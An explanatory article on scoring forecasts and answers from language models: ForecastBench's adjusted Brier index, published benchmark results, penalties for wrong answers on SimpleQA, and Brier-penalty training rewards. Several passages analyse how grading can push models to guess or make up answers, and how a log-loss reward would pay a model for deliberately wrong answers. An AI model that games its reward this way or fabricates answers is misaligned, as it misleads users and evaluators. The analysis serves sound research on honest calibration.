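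ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares models with people, changed its official metric in March 2026. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), it had previously used a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of each question. The adjustment subtracts an estimate of how hard the question is and adds back the average difficulty, so that forecasters who answered different questions can be compared. The new metric, the *adjusted Brier index*, puts the average on a scale where higher is better:

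$$\text{index} = 100 \times \Big(1 - \sqrt{\text{average adjusted Brier score}}\Big)$$

Without the adjustment, always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50 and perfect forecasts give 100. The square root doesn't change the ranking of forecasters with different averages, but it does slightly change their incentives. For a single question, the index is 100 times one minus the absolute gap between probability and outcome, which isn't a proper score. This effect shrinks as questions are added, so it matters little on a benchmark with hundreds of questions.

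Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses peer scores that compare forecasters by the logarithm of the probability each gave to the actual outcome. According to the references in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Metaculus's leaderboard for AI models fits a skill score to these comparisons. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) defines both log loss and the original Brier score, which covers every possible outcome. It raises probabilities below 0.001 to 0.001 when computing log loss, so the loss on a single forecast cannot exceed about 6.9.

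Recent results depend heavily on the questions. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on ForecastBench. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which used 4,974 questions, the best language model working alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, compared with 0.0757 for a recalibrated forecast from an external source. The model's skill relative to that forecast was −25%, but the gap looks much smaller on the unadjusted index, where the two would score 69.2 and 72.5. Combining the external forecast with language models improved its Brier score by 3.4% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

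These raw scores can't be compared with those from other benchmarks. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives superforecasters a Brier score of 0.096 on ForecastBench. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites 0.15 to 0.20 as typical for superforecasters on prediction-market questions, and compares this range with Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.227 on the paper's own set of 300 questions. The human scores differ by up to a factor of two, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far the model was behind people.

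A competition to predict whether AI systems will answer benchmark questions correctly also needs a baseline. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.199 before the predictor had seen any of a system's answers, compared with 0.250 for always predicting a probability of one half. With only 39 cases, the 90% interval ran from 0.166 to 0.227. Always predicting the systems' average success rate would have been a harder baseline to beat.

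### Accuracy and guessing

Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading encourages models to make things up. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p > 0$.

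OpenAI's post about the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if $p$ is above $t$. Net benefit weights false positives by the same ratio. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the two models would score −56 and −201 per 100 questions. GPT-5 Thinking Mini scores higher at any target above about 4%. Neither model was told of a penalty during the test, so these totals don't show how they would behave under one.

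*Humanity's First Exam* keeps the older rule of giving zero for a refusal or an empty answer. This is easier to defend than on SimpleQA because the exam's questions are meant to be easy enough that a reliable model should answer them all. However, a model still can't improve its score by declining to answer questions it would get wrong.

### Proper scores as training rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, apply a proper score during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever its confidence. They have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer, and subtract the Brier penalty from the reward:

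$$\text{reward} = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence $q = p$, which gives $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Log loss would not have this second property, because its penalty is unbounded. If the model reported its confidence $p$ honestly, its expected reward would be $p$ minus the entropy of $p$. At $p = 0.5$ that is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, whereas a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. The model would therefore gain by giving deliberately wrong answers whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues limit their guarantee to bounded proper scores for this reason. The objection applies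 to adding the penalty to a reward for correctness, not to using log loss to evaluate probabilities for answers that a model has already given.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages:

| | Ordinary reward | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |

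The first column is what we would expect from a model with 100% confidence in every answer, since its Brier score and calibration error would both equal its error rate of 37%. In the second column, a constant confidence of 62% would already give a Brier score of 0.235. Most of the improvement in the Brier score therefore came from lowering the model's confidence to the right overall level, and only about 0.025 came from telling right answers from wrong ones.
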